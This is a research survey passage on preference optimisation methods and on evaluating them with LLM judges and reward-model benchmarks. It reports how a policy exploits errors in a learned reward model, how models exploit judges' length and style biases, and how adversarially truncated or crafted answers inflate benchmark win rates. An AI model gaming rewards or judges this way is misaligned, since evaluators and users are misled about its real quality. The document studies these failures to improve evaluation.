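The two sets of results are compatible. Guo and colleagues had an outside reward model score five answers to every prompt before choosing any, which gave them much more information than a model's own uncertainty provides. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their result is evidence against that method in online DPO, not careful selection in general.

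### A judge whose preferences are known

With an ordinary dataset, a poor benchmark score has at least two possible explanations. The method may have learned the labels badly, or it may have learned them well while the benchmark's judge applies different criteria from those behind the labels. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the second explanation by using one 340-billion-parameter reward model both to label answers to 120,000 prompts and to score the trained models. They treated this reward model's judgments as ground truth.

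They also trained a second reward model on the labelled pairs alone, as a developer with human labels would have to do. RPO is their own method, which uses the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. These are win rates against the SFT model on held-out prompts, in per cent:

| Method | Source of the training signal | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Pairs labelled by the true judge | 70.5 | 81.7 |
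| Offline SimPO | Pairs labelled by the true judge | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| Offline KTO | Pairs labelled by the true judge | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Online RLOO | True judge | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Online RPO | True judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Online RLOO | Learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |
| Online RPO | Learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |

DPO and SimPO were again close, and which one scored higher depended on model size. The larger finding is that, at 8 billion parameters, online RPO beat offline DPO by 8 points when trained with the true judge but lost by 13 when trained with the learned reward model. During training, the learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, so the language model was exploiting errors in the reward model. With an ordinary dataset, nobody could have tracked the true judge's scores.

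This result qualifies earlier comparisons, in which online training usually won even with learned reward models. Sun and colleagues trained their reward model simply and did not study how to improve it, so online training might have kept its advantage with a better one. Their 70-billion-parameter results also come from single runs.

The known judge also made small effects easier to see. Training on real users' prompts gave higher rewards than training on synthetic prompts, but MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show the difference. The experiment cannot test the effect of noise in the labels, because its judge's labels are always consistent, while people in a group would sometimes disagree.

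### When DPO and RLHF aim at different models

DPO's derivation suggests that it reaches the same optimum as RLHF more directly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the two share an optimum if the reward model can represent the true rewards and the language model can represent the ideal policy, meaning the ideal probabilities for every answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when a further condition fails, some other model has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum.

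No real language model can represent every possible set of probabilities, because changing its weights to favour one answer also affects others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can go wrong using an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Their model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's.

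Suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. DPO tries to make β times the gap between their log-ratios equal the true reward gap of 1. That gap in log-ratios is θ, so with beta at 2, θ ends up near 0.5. If nearly all the pairs compare B with C instead, the same reasoning gives a θ near −1:

| Data | θ | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2.00 |
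| Mostly A against C | 0.5 | 50.6 | 18.6 | 30.7 | 1.88 |
| Mostly B against C | −1 | 9.0 | 66.5 | 24.5 | 2.42 |

The first dataset makes the model worse than before and the second makes it better, even though every label follows the true preferences, however many labels there are. RLHF can avoid this problem. As long as some pairs include B, a separate reward model can learn that B is best, and the final stage then raises B's probability.

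The example proves that the mix of comparisons can reverse a result even with perfect labels. It does not show how often this happens in a model with billions of weights, which is far more flexible than the model in the example.

### Answers missing from the data

A dataset can also leave the outcome open because some answers never appear in it. Take two prompts, one about boiling an egg and one about poaching an egg. For each, the model can give a clear answer, a vague one or an off-topic one, with starting probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. For boiling, the dataset prefers clear to vague and vague to off-topic. For poaching, it only prefers clear to vague. Here are two possible results for the poaching prompt:

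| Model | Clear (%) | Vague (%) | Off-topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Result 1 | 85 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Result 2 | 30 | 3 | 67 |

In both results, the clear answer is ten times as probable as the vague one, so the DPO loss is the same. The poaching data therefore doesn't favour the good model over the one that is off topic two thirds of the time. The boiling data might help if the network generalises from it to poaching, but that depends on the model and how it trains.

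The technical term is coverage. If μ(y|x) is the probability of an answer in the data, coverage requires the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x), over answers that the model π writes, to stay below some limit. If an answer is missing from the data, μ is zero and the ratio is infinite. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a theorem by Song and colleagues showing that offline methods such as DPO need this condition to hold for every model that training might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs it only for the best one. Result 2 would show up in online training, because the model would write off-topic answers and receive low rewards for them.

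That protection requires a reward model that scores unfamiliar answers correctly, and the learned reward model of Sun and colleagues failed to do this. The argument against DPO is also incomplete. Gopalan and colleagues point out that Song's example shows that a bad solution exists, but that it is unclear whether DPO would ever reach it.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

In result 2, the probability of the clear answer fell from 45% to 30% although the data always preferred it. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The DPO loss allows both answers in a pair to lose probability, so the effect on the model depends largely on which other answers gain it. The model may improve if these are good answers outside the dataset, but if they are off topic, it gets worse while its loss falls.

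Displacement is not always harmful. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six hyperparameter values for each. A reward model compared their replies to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 and other models. Neither a higher probability for the preferred answers nor a wider gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers reliably improved performance. A curve fitted the relation between the preferred answers' probability and performance about 25% better than a straight line, which suggests that an intermediate probability works best.

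Slightly lower probabilities went with more varied replies, and higher ones with better recall of facts. Shi and colleagues suggest watching the ten most probable next tokens for signs that training has gone too far. If their combined probability shrinks, the output is becoming random. If their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, starts to fall after rising, other tokens are displacing those in the preferred answers. The many measurements come from a limited number of training runs, so they show a correlation but do not prove that lower probability caused the better replies.

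DPO can also reduce its loss without making the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one. With beta at 0.1, the two become equally probable only when the loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.41, and longer answers often start with much larger gaps. Chen and colleagues trained three models on HH with three seeds each and found that DPO rarely corrected a wrong ranking before overfitting began, and mostly widened the gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Results from one starting model may therefore not hold for another simply because the second initially misranks different pairs.

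### Which failures the theory predicts

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a DPO result to change with the mix of comparisons, even if the labels are equally accurate. The theory also predicts problems when the answers in the dataset differ greatly from the model's own, because the loss then leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined. This fits the experiments of Tang and colleagues, in which answers from an online run helped most when the model was trained on them in roughly their original order. When several models have the same loss, the gradient method, learning rate or seed may determine which one training produces.

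The theory is much less help with the disputes over DPO variants. DPO, IPO and SimPO all learn from the same fixed pairs and share the same gaps in coverage, so the theory gives no reason to expect one of them to win by six points. It also doesn't cover a doubled token in the prompt, a badly chosen beta or a judge biased toward long answers. Most of the theory's results describe the optimum, and real training can fail well before reaching it. With direct access to the true judge, online RLOO should have had every advantage over offline DPO, but at 70 billion parameters it scored 3.2 points lower. Sun and colleagues report that RLOO's training became unstable partway through.

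## Benchmarks that use a language model as judge

Sun and colleagues could score their models with the same judge that had labelled the training data. Most researchers have no such judge, so they test open-ended chat by using a strong language model to pick the better answer. Many preference optimisation papers rely mainly on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which all work this way. These benchmarks made results from different teams easier to compare, but their scores also depend on the judge's preferences and version.

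### How each benchmark produces a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench because the standard tests barely distinguished chat models from their base models, although users strongly preferred the chat models. Those tests mostly had short answers that a program could mark. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 replies from 1 to 10, and the average is the model's score.

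AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing a single model, Stanford's Alpaca. Its 805 instructions represent what people typed into Alpaca's web demo. In version 2, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and judges the comparisons. It sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on three prompts would give 40%.

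Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard to separate models of similar quality. They took the prompts from the voting site Chatbot Arena:

1. They sorted an initial pool of 200,000 prompts into about 4,000 topics, after removing duplicates and prompts not in English.
2. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. The team kept prompts with at least six and drew two from each of 250 topics.
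3. For each of the 500 prompts, the judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer. It then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 and chooses one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse.
4. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model.
5. A Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into a win rate, and repeated resampling of the verdicts gives a confidence interval.

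The judge answers the question itself before grading because the answers it is grading can otherwise mislead it. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 solved the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution that it had written separately.

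These benchmarks fix the prompts, baseline and judge, so win rates from two teams measure the same thing, which was not true when each team wrote its own prompts and judging instructions. The tests are also cheap, at $10 per model for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval and $20 for Arena-Hard, according to Li and colleagues. *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, cites AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as examples of tests that every academic paper uses.

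In early tests on MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. But GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models that differed widely in quality. Preference optimisation papers usually compare models trained from the same starting point, so the lower figure is more relevant.

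MT-Bench is also too coarse for such comparisons. It gave DPO and SimPO identical scores on both Mistral models. Among 20 well-known models, Li and colleagues found that its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of pairs, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

### Length and the regression that corrects for it

AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, developers could exploit this preference far more than they could with human readers. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates in per cent:

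| Model | Answers requested | Raw | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 22.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Detailed | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Concise | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Standard | 15.8 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Detailed | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Concise | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Standard | 15.7 | 25.3 |
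| Claude 2.1 | Detailed | 24.4 | 30.3 |

The corrected figures come from a regression that predicts the judge's choice on each prompt:

P(model wins) = σ( q + g + φ · tanh(d / s) )

Here q is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, and g adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The difference in length between the two answers is d, and its standard deviation is s. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average the resulting predictions over all 805 instructions.

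Suppose that q + g is −1 for two models on some prompt and that φ is 0.8 for both. One model's answer is a standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other's is a standard deviation shorter. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, length adds 0.61 for the first model and subtracts 0.61 for the second. Their predicted chances of winning are σ(−0.39), or 40%, and σ(−1.61), or 17%. Without the length term, both models would have a predicted chance of σ(−1), or 27%, so the 23-point gap is due entirely to length.

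The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The June 2023 GPT-4 rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several preference-trained open models fell. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

Correcting for length leaves some of the problem in place. Changing one sentence in Claude 2.1's instructions still raised its score by 12 points, almost twice SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO. Part of that gain may be deserved, since a very short answer can omit something useful, and the regression cannot separate padding from extra content. Interconnects describes the PPO models from Ivison and colleagues' experiments as "extremely yappy" despite their high length-controlled scores.

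A correction for length can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the win rate to 12.2%. Even a single crafted answer that ignores the instruction can score highly on benchmarks of this kind when it is given to every prompt.

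The original Arena-Hard score has no length correction, but Li and colleagues later added one that also covers headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the same request lowered the score from 41.7 to 39.8, and asking for as much formatting as possible lowered it to 34.9. The drop to 34.9 may mean that heavy formatting made the answers worse, or that the correction subtracts too much.

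### Position, formatting and self-preference

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question, then had language models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time and otherwise mostly favoured the first answer. An early Claude model was consistent only 24% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, since even people might struggle to choose between such similar answers. However, two variants of DPO can also produce similar answers.

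Position bias is the easiest of these problems to handle. Arena-Hard shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, AlpacaEval randomises the order, and MT-Bench grades one answer at a time. None of these measures helps with a judge's preference for a certain style, because an answer's position doesn't change its style.

People share some of the judge preferences that look like bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges with two human readers on 30 pairs of answers, one formatted with markdown and the other in plain prose. Four judges chose markdown almost every time, much more often than the readers did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as the readers. With so few pairs and readers, the size of the bias is uncertain, but the comparison shows why a judge's preferences have to be checked against people's before anyone corrects for them.

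A judge may also prefer its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same models against GPT-4 Turbo, with these length-controlled win rates in per cent:

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus tested | Mistral Large tested | GPT-4 (June 2023) tested | GPT-3.5 Turbo tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

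Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, and scored the other models 4 to 10 points higher. Claude 3 Opus scored itself higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, and the other three models lower. All three judges put the models in the same order, which Dubois and colleagues find reassuring, but the gaps between models were much less stable. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 15.1 points when Claude 3 Opus was the judge and by only 2.0 when Mistral Large was. This matters for a paper that claims a gain of six points, because the claim depends on the size of the gap as well as the order.

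Self-preference is particularly relevant to preference optimisation because GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and a close relative of GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A model trained on UltraFeedback can therefore raise its score by learning to write what that family of models scores highly, whether or not people like it too. All the methods in a comparison may benefit, but the one that fits the labels most closely would probably benefit most.

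### When the judge changes

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeArena* that most of these benchmarks specify a closed judge model, which its owner can update without notice or retire. GPT-4o, the usual judge for a multilingual version of Arena-Hard, is being retired. After a judge is retired, a team that wants to add a new method to an old table must either rescore every earlier model with a new judge or compare scores from different judges, which are not equivalent.

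Changing the judge affects some results more than others. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports that two judges ranked DPO settings similarly for all but the smallest model. But when Lanchantin and colleagues replaced one GPT-4 judge with another, the order of online DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard reversed. Changing the judge may also change which prompts are scored. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined to assess a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none when given identical prompts.

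The benchmarks have also changed. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 prompts, up from 500, and uses o3-mini as the baseline for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Its code uses GPT-4.1 as the default judge, while the official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. When Lushtaku and colleagues tested the open model Olmo 3 7B with the same judge for both versions, it scored 51% on the first and 13% on the second. Comparing Arena-Hard scores across papers therefore requires knowing which version each paper used.

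### *Style Outweighs Substance*

Many papers that report mainly chat scores claim broader benefits, such as better reasoning or less harmful behaviour. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the scores support such claims, using Arena-Hard and models that were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B.

Feuer and colleagues first asked the judge to rate each answer overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across four judges, the models' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores. The average was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges give far more weight to some criteria than to others. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because the same judge gave all the ratings at once and its overall judgement of an answer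 may have influenced its ratings on the individual criteria. Correctness also had a high correlation, as expected when the models range from a tiny 2022 model to GPT-4.

The next experiment changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues took the best-scoring model's answers and altered every one in the same way, then measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost (%) |
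|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63 |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96 |

An important error in every answer lowered the model's score only slightly, which is worrying. The comparison with sarcasm is less fair, because one wrong fact leaves most of a long answer intact, while a change of tone affects every sentence. The team used GPT-4o mini as the judge to save money, and a stronger model might catch more errors.

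Finally, they compared chat scores with tests that have known answers. SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items in all, into measures of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took three models that had been through SFT on different datasets and compared each with a version that had also been through DPO on UltraFeedback:

| SFT data | Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
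|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu | SFT and DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie | SFT and DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat | SFT and DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

The Magpie model with DPO had by far the highest Arena-Hard score, but it did worse on all three other measures than the Tulu model without DPO, which had the lowest Arena-Hard score. This is the paper's best evidence that a chat score is a poor guide to the rest of a model's behaviour. DPO also reduced world knowledge every time, by more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following were small enough to be chance.

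Feuer and colleagues go further and state that judge preferences do not correlate with any of the three measures. Their safety results are less clear, because DPO raised safety in all three cases, and most for Magpie, where it also raised the Arena-Hard score most. The evidence is also limited to one judged benchmark, one preference dataset and small models, and they caution against assuming that every judged benchmark has the same biases.

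### Later tests of the same question

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of over 4,000 models on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks with rankings for helpfulness and honesty. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the average benchmark score and each preference ranking was between 0.04 and 0.20. This supports the view that the benchmarks and the preference rankings measure different things.

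Giving some benchmark questions more weight than others raised the correlation between benchmark scores and preference rankings to about 0.7 in three of the four comparisons and to 0.33 in the fourth. The fixed questions therefore contain information about preferences that a simple average obscures. However, reward models produced the preference rankings, and the one for honesty was trained on GPT-4's ratings. The study shows that benchmarks and simulated preferences disagree, but not which is the better guide to a model's actual honesty.

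*JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that harmfulness makes a judge less likely to choose an answer, but doesn't rule that answer out. It measured how well single traits predict which answer a judge will choose. The more harmful answer won 39% of the time, the more verbose one 59% and the more assertive one 65%. These traits overlap, so the figures don't show what caused the choices.

### What a chat score leaves out

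A higher chat score does not necessarily mean a safer or more honest model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work on MT-Bench "largely neglects safety". Arena-Hard's instructions to the judge cover mistakes, helpfulness, relevance and concision, but not harm. Its prompts are mostly technical problems that give a model little opportunity to do anything dangerous, so a model could become much more willing to help with a crime without losing points. Feuer and colleagues found that most models received nearly the same safety rating on these prompts.

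Honesty is harder to test. Feuer and colleagues used world knowledge as a proxy, reasoning that a model cannot tell the truth if it does not know it, but a knowledgeable model can still mislead. Ivison and colleagues measured truthfulness more directly and found that PPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on truthfulness. Reporting only the AlpacaEval 2 result would have hidden PPO's lower truthfulness, which matters for alignment.

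An LLM judge used for a separate safety test may not apply the policy it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that judges adapted poorly to safety policies that differed from the one they seemed to have learned in training. They followed the new rules better when the task was disguised as sorting texts into category 1 and category 2. A company that gives a judge the company's policy may therefore end up applying the policy of the laboratory that trained the judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that there is a conflict of interest when a model assesses the safety of its own outputs or those of a closely related model.

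### Open judges with fixed versions

An open judge solves the problem of withdrawal, since anyone can keep a copy of its weights. JudgeArena, which Lushtaku and colleagues released in August 2026, runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the multilingual Arena-Hard through one program with any judge the user chooses. Its default prompt asks for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer and converts the difference into a probability:

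P(B beats A) = σ( 0.3 · (score of B − score of A) )

If the judge gives two answers scores of 8 and 5, the higher-scoring answer has a 71% chance of winning. With scores of 9 and 8, the chance is 57%. The program saves the judge's prompt, the settings, the software versions and every verdict, so that another team can repeat the evaluation or reanalyse the results.

To choose a judge, Lushtaku and colleagues compared verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, on English prompts. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

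| Judge | Prompt | Kappa with human votes | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | JudgeArena | 0.17 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (closed) | JudgeArena | 0.17 | $0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (closed) | Arena-Hard | 0.16 | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | AlpacaEval | 0.11 | $0.38 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B (open) | Its own | 0.08 | $0.74 |

The open Gemma model did as well as the best closed judge tested and cost about half as much. The closed judges were small, cheap models, so this does not show that Gemma matches the strongest ones. The values were low for every judge. Votes between today's strong models are much harder to predict than those behind the 85% agreement from 2023, and people disagree about them too. When the team relabelled 200 comparisons themselves, their kappa was only 0.2. They write that the judges did better than this, but every value in their table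 is below 0.2.

JudgeArena can also estimate a model's Elo rating by replacing the human votes with the judge's. The estimates were off by 54 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO equals about 75 Elo points, so an error of this size could hide most of it unless the errors for both models were in the same direction. The tool is better suited to placing a new model among very different ones than to choosing between two loss functions.

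Using a fixed judge makes a score repeatable, but the score can still be wrong. JudgeArena scores can't be compared with those on the original leaderboards, and often can't be compared with those from other versions of JudgeArena, so a fair comparison requires rerunning every method. Lushtaku and colleagues also warn that users could adjust the judge until their own method looks good. They hope a default judge and shared records will discourage this, but a complete record of one evaluation doesn't show how many others a team tried first.

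### Several judges and human checks

Using more than one judge can reduce a preference for one developer's models. With GPT-4 Turbo as Arena-Hard's judge, OpenAI's models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. With Gemini 1.5 Pro added as a second judge, OpenAI's models ranked 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and Anthropic's 0.4 higher. Li and colleagues tested only nine models, so the shift is suggestive at best. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.965 for the two judges together, 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone and 0.952 for Gemini alone.

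A panel of judges cannot remove a bias that all its members share. Feuer and colleagues tried four judges from two companies, and style predicted the overall score almost perfectly for each one. Choosing judges that differ in a known way helps. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of four judges, Skywork, had no length bias, and warned that overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

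More specialised judges have a mixed record. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges fine-tuned on preference data were more robust than ordinary models. Yet the fine-tuned Skywork-Critic had the lowest agreement with people in the JudgeArena tests, so the benefit of fine-tuning may not carry over to new models and prompts. The 2025 paper also found that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, and that this happens substantially less when the judge writes one set of criteria per question and applies it to every pair.

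Human votes remain the main way to find out whether a judge works for a given purpose, and a modest number can be enough to rule one out. Lushtaku and colleagues compared three open judges with up to 200 human votes in each language. In three languages they could not show that the judges did better than chance, and JudgeArena now excludes those languages by default. To check a judge's comparison of two DPO variants in the same way, people could vote on a random sample of the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Confirming a lead of a few points would require a large sample, and the voters may share the judge's bias towards long and confident answers.

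## Shared benchmarks for reward models and training algorithms

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard fix the prompts, the baseline answers and the judge, but they accept models trained in any way. When a SimPO model outscores a DPO model, the cause may therefore be the loss, the starting model, the data or the tuning. A reward-model benchmark gives every reward model the same answers to rank and requires no language-model training. Only a training benchmark compares algorithms directly, because it fixes the starting model, the data, the code and the final test, and lets each team change only the algorithm.

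### RewardBench

Developers used to test reward models on pairs held back from the preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, explain why this worked poorly. Annotators disagree so often in Anthropic's and OpenAI's early datasets that accuracy has a ceiling of 60 to 70%, and newer datasets such as UltraFeedback came without a test set. Lambert and colleagues instead assembled 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one of them better for a reason that people could check:

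| Section | Prompts | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A good reply from a chat model | A clearly weaker reply |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers the question | Looks good but often answers a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | Contains a bug or an error |

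The reward model scores each answer separately and passes if the better one scores higher, so random scores would pass half the time. The final score gives the four sections equal weight and adds the older test sets at half weight. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled the data for SimPO's July 2024 update, got

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

The same test works for a model trained with DPO, because β · log(π/π₀) serves as its reward. But a good DPO model is not necessarily a good reward model. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model scored 76.1 overall but only 52.8 on the older test sets, where the ordinary reward models near the top of the table scored about 71 to 75.

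*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best reward models had already passed 95% on the benchmark, which left little room to tell them apart. It also notes that GPT-4 decided which answer counted as correct for some of the Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. The prompts cover six domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), staying on topic, and ties. In every domain except ties, the reward model scores four answers and passes only if it gives the single correct one the highest score, so random scoring would pass 25% of the time.

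The ties domain uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training would push the language model towards one correct colour more strongly than away from errors. The final score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so each of the 102 ties questions counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 questions about staying on topic.

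Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. Some of the drop probably comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that picks the better of two answers 90% of the time would do this only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its mistakes were independent.

### Best-of-N and PPO

A reward-model benchmark is useful to developers if it predicts what happens when they use the reward model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2 and a programming test, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score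 and its average best-of-N result was 0.87. This is strong evidence that RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N performance, but best-of-N is an easy case because the benchmark also tests how well a reward model picks the best of several fixed answers.

The results were less clear with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Poor reward models produced poor results. But those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced models about as good as Tulu 3 8B DPO, which averaged 60.3, so a much higher benchmark score could make hardly any difference after training.

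Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Their developers had built them from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the model being trained with PPO was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Both come from the same Llama base model, but the difference in their later tuning was enough to cause the poor results. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt performance, though less. The team repeated the affected runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

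Other teams have also found that a reward model's benchmark score can fail to predict training results. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with comparable benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard score after RLHF. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to reward longer answers, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.

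A benchmark closer to the intended task may better predict the results of training with a reward model. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained one starting model with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. The comparison favours the cultural benchmark because it was designed for the purpose.

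### Accuracy and score variance

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between their scores. Suppose a model writes four answers, listed from worst to best, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The order is correct, but RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others, gives the best answer a weight of only 0.53 − 0.51 = 0.02. A second reward model scores the same answers 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. It puts the middle two in the wrong order but gives the best answer a weight of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, thirty times as much.

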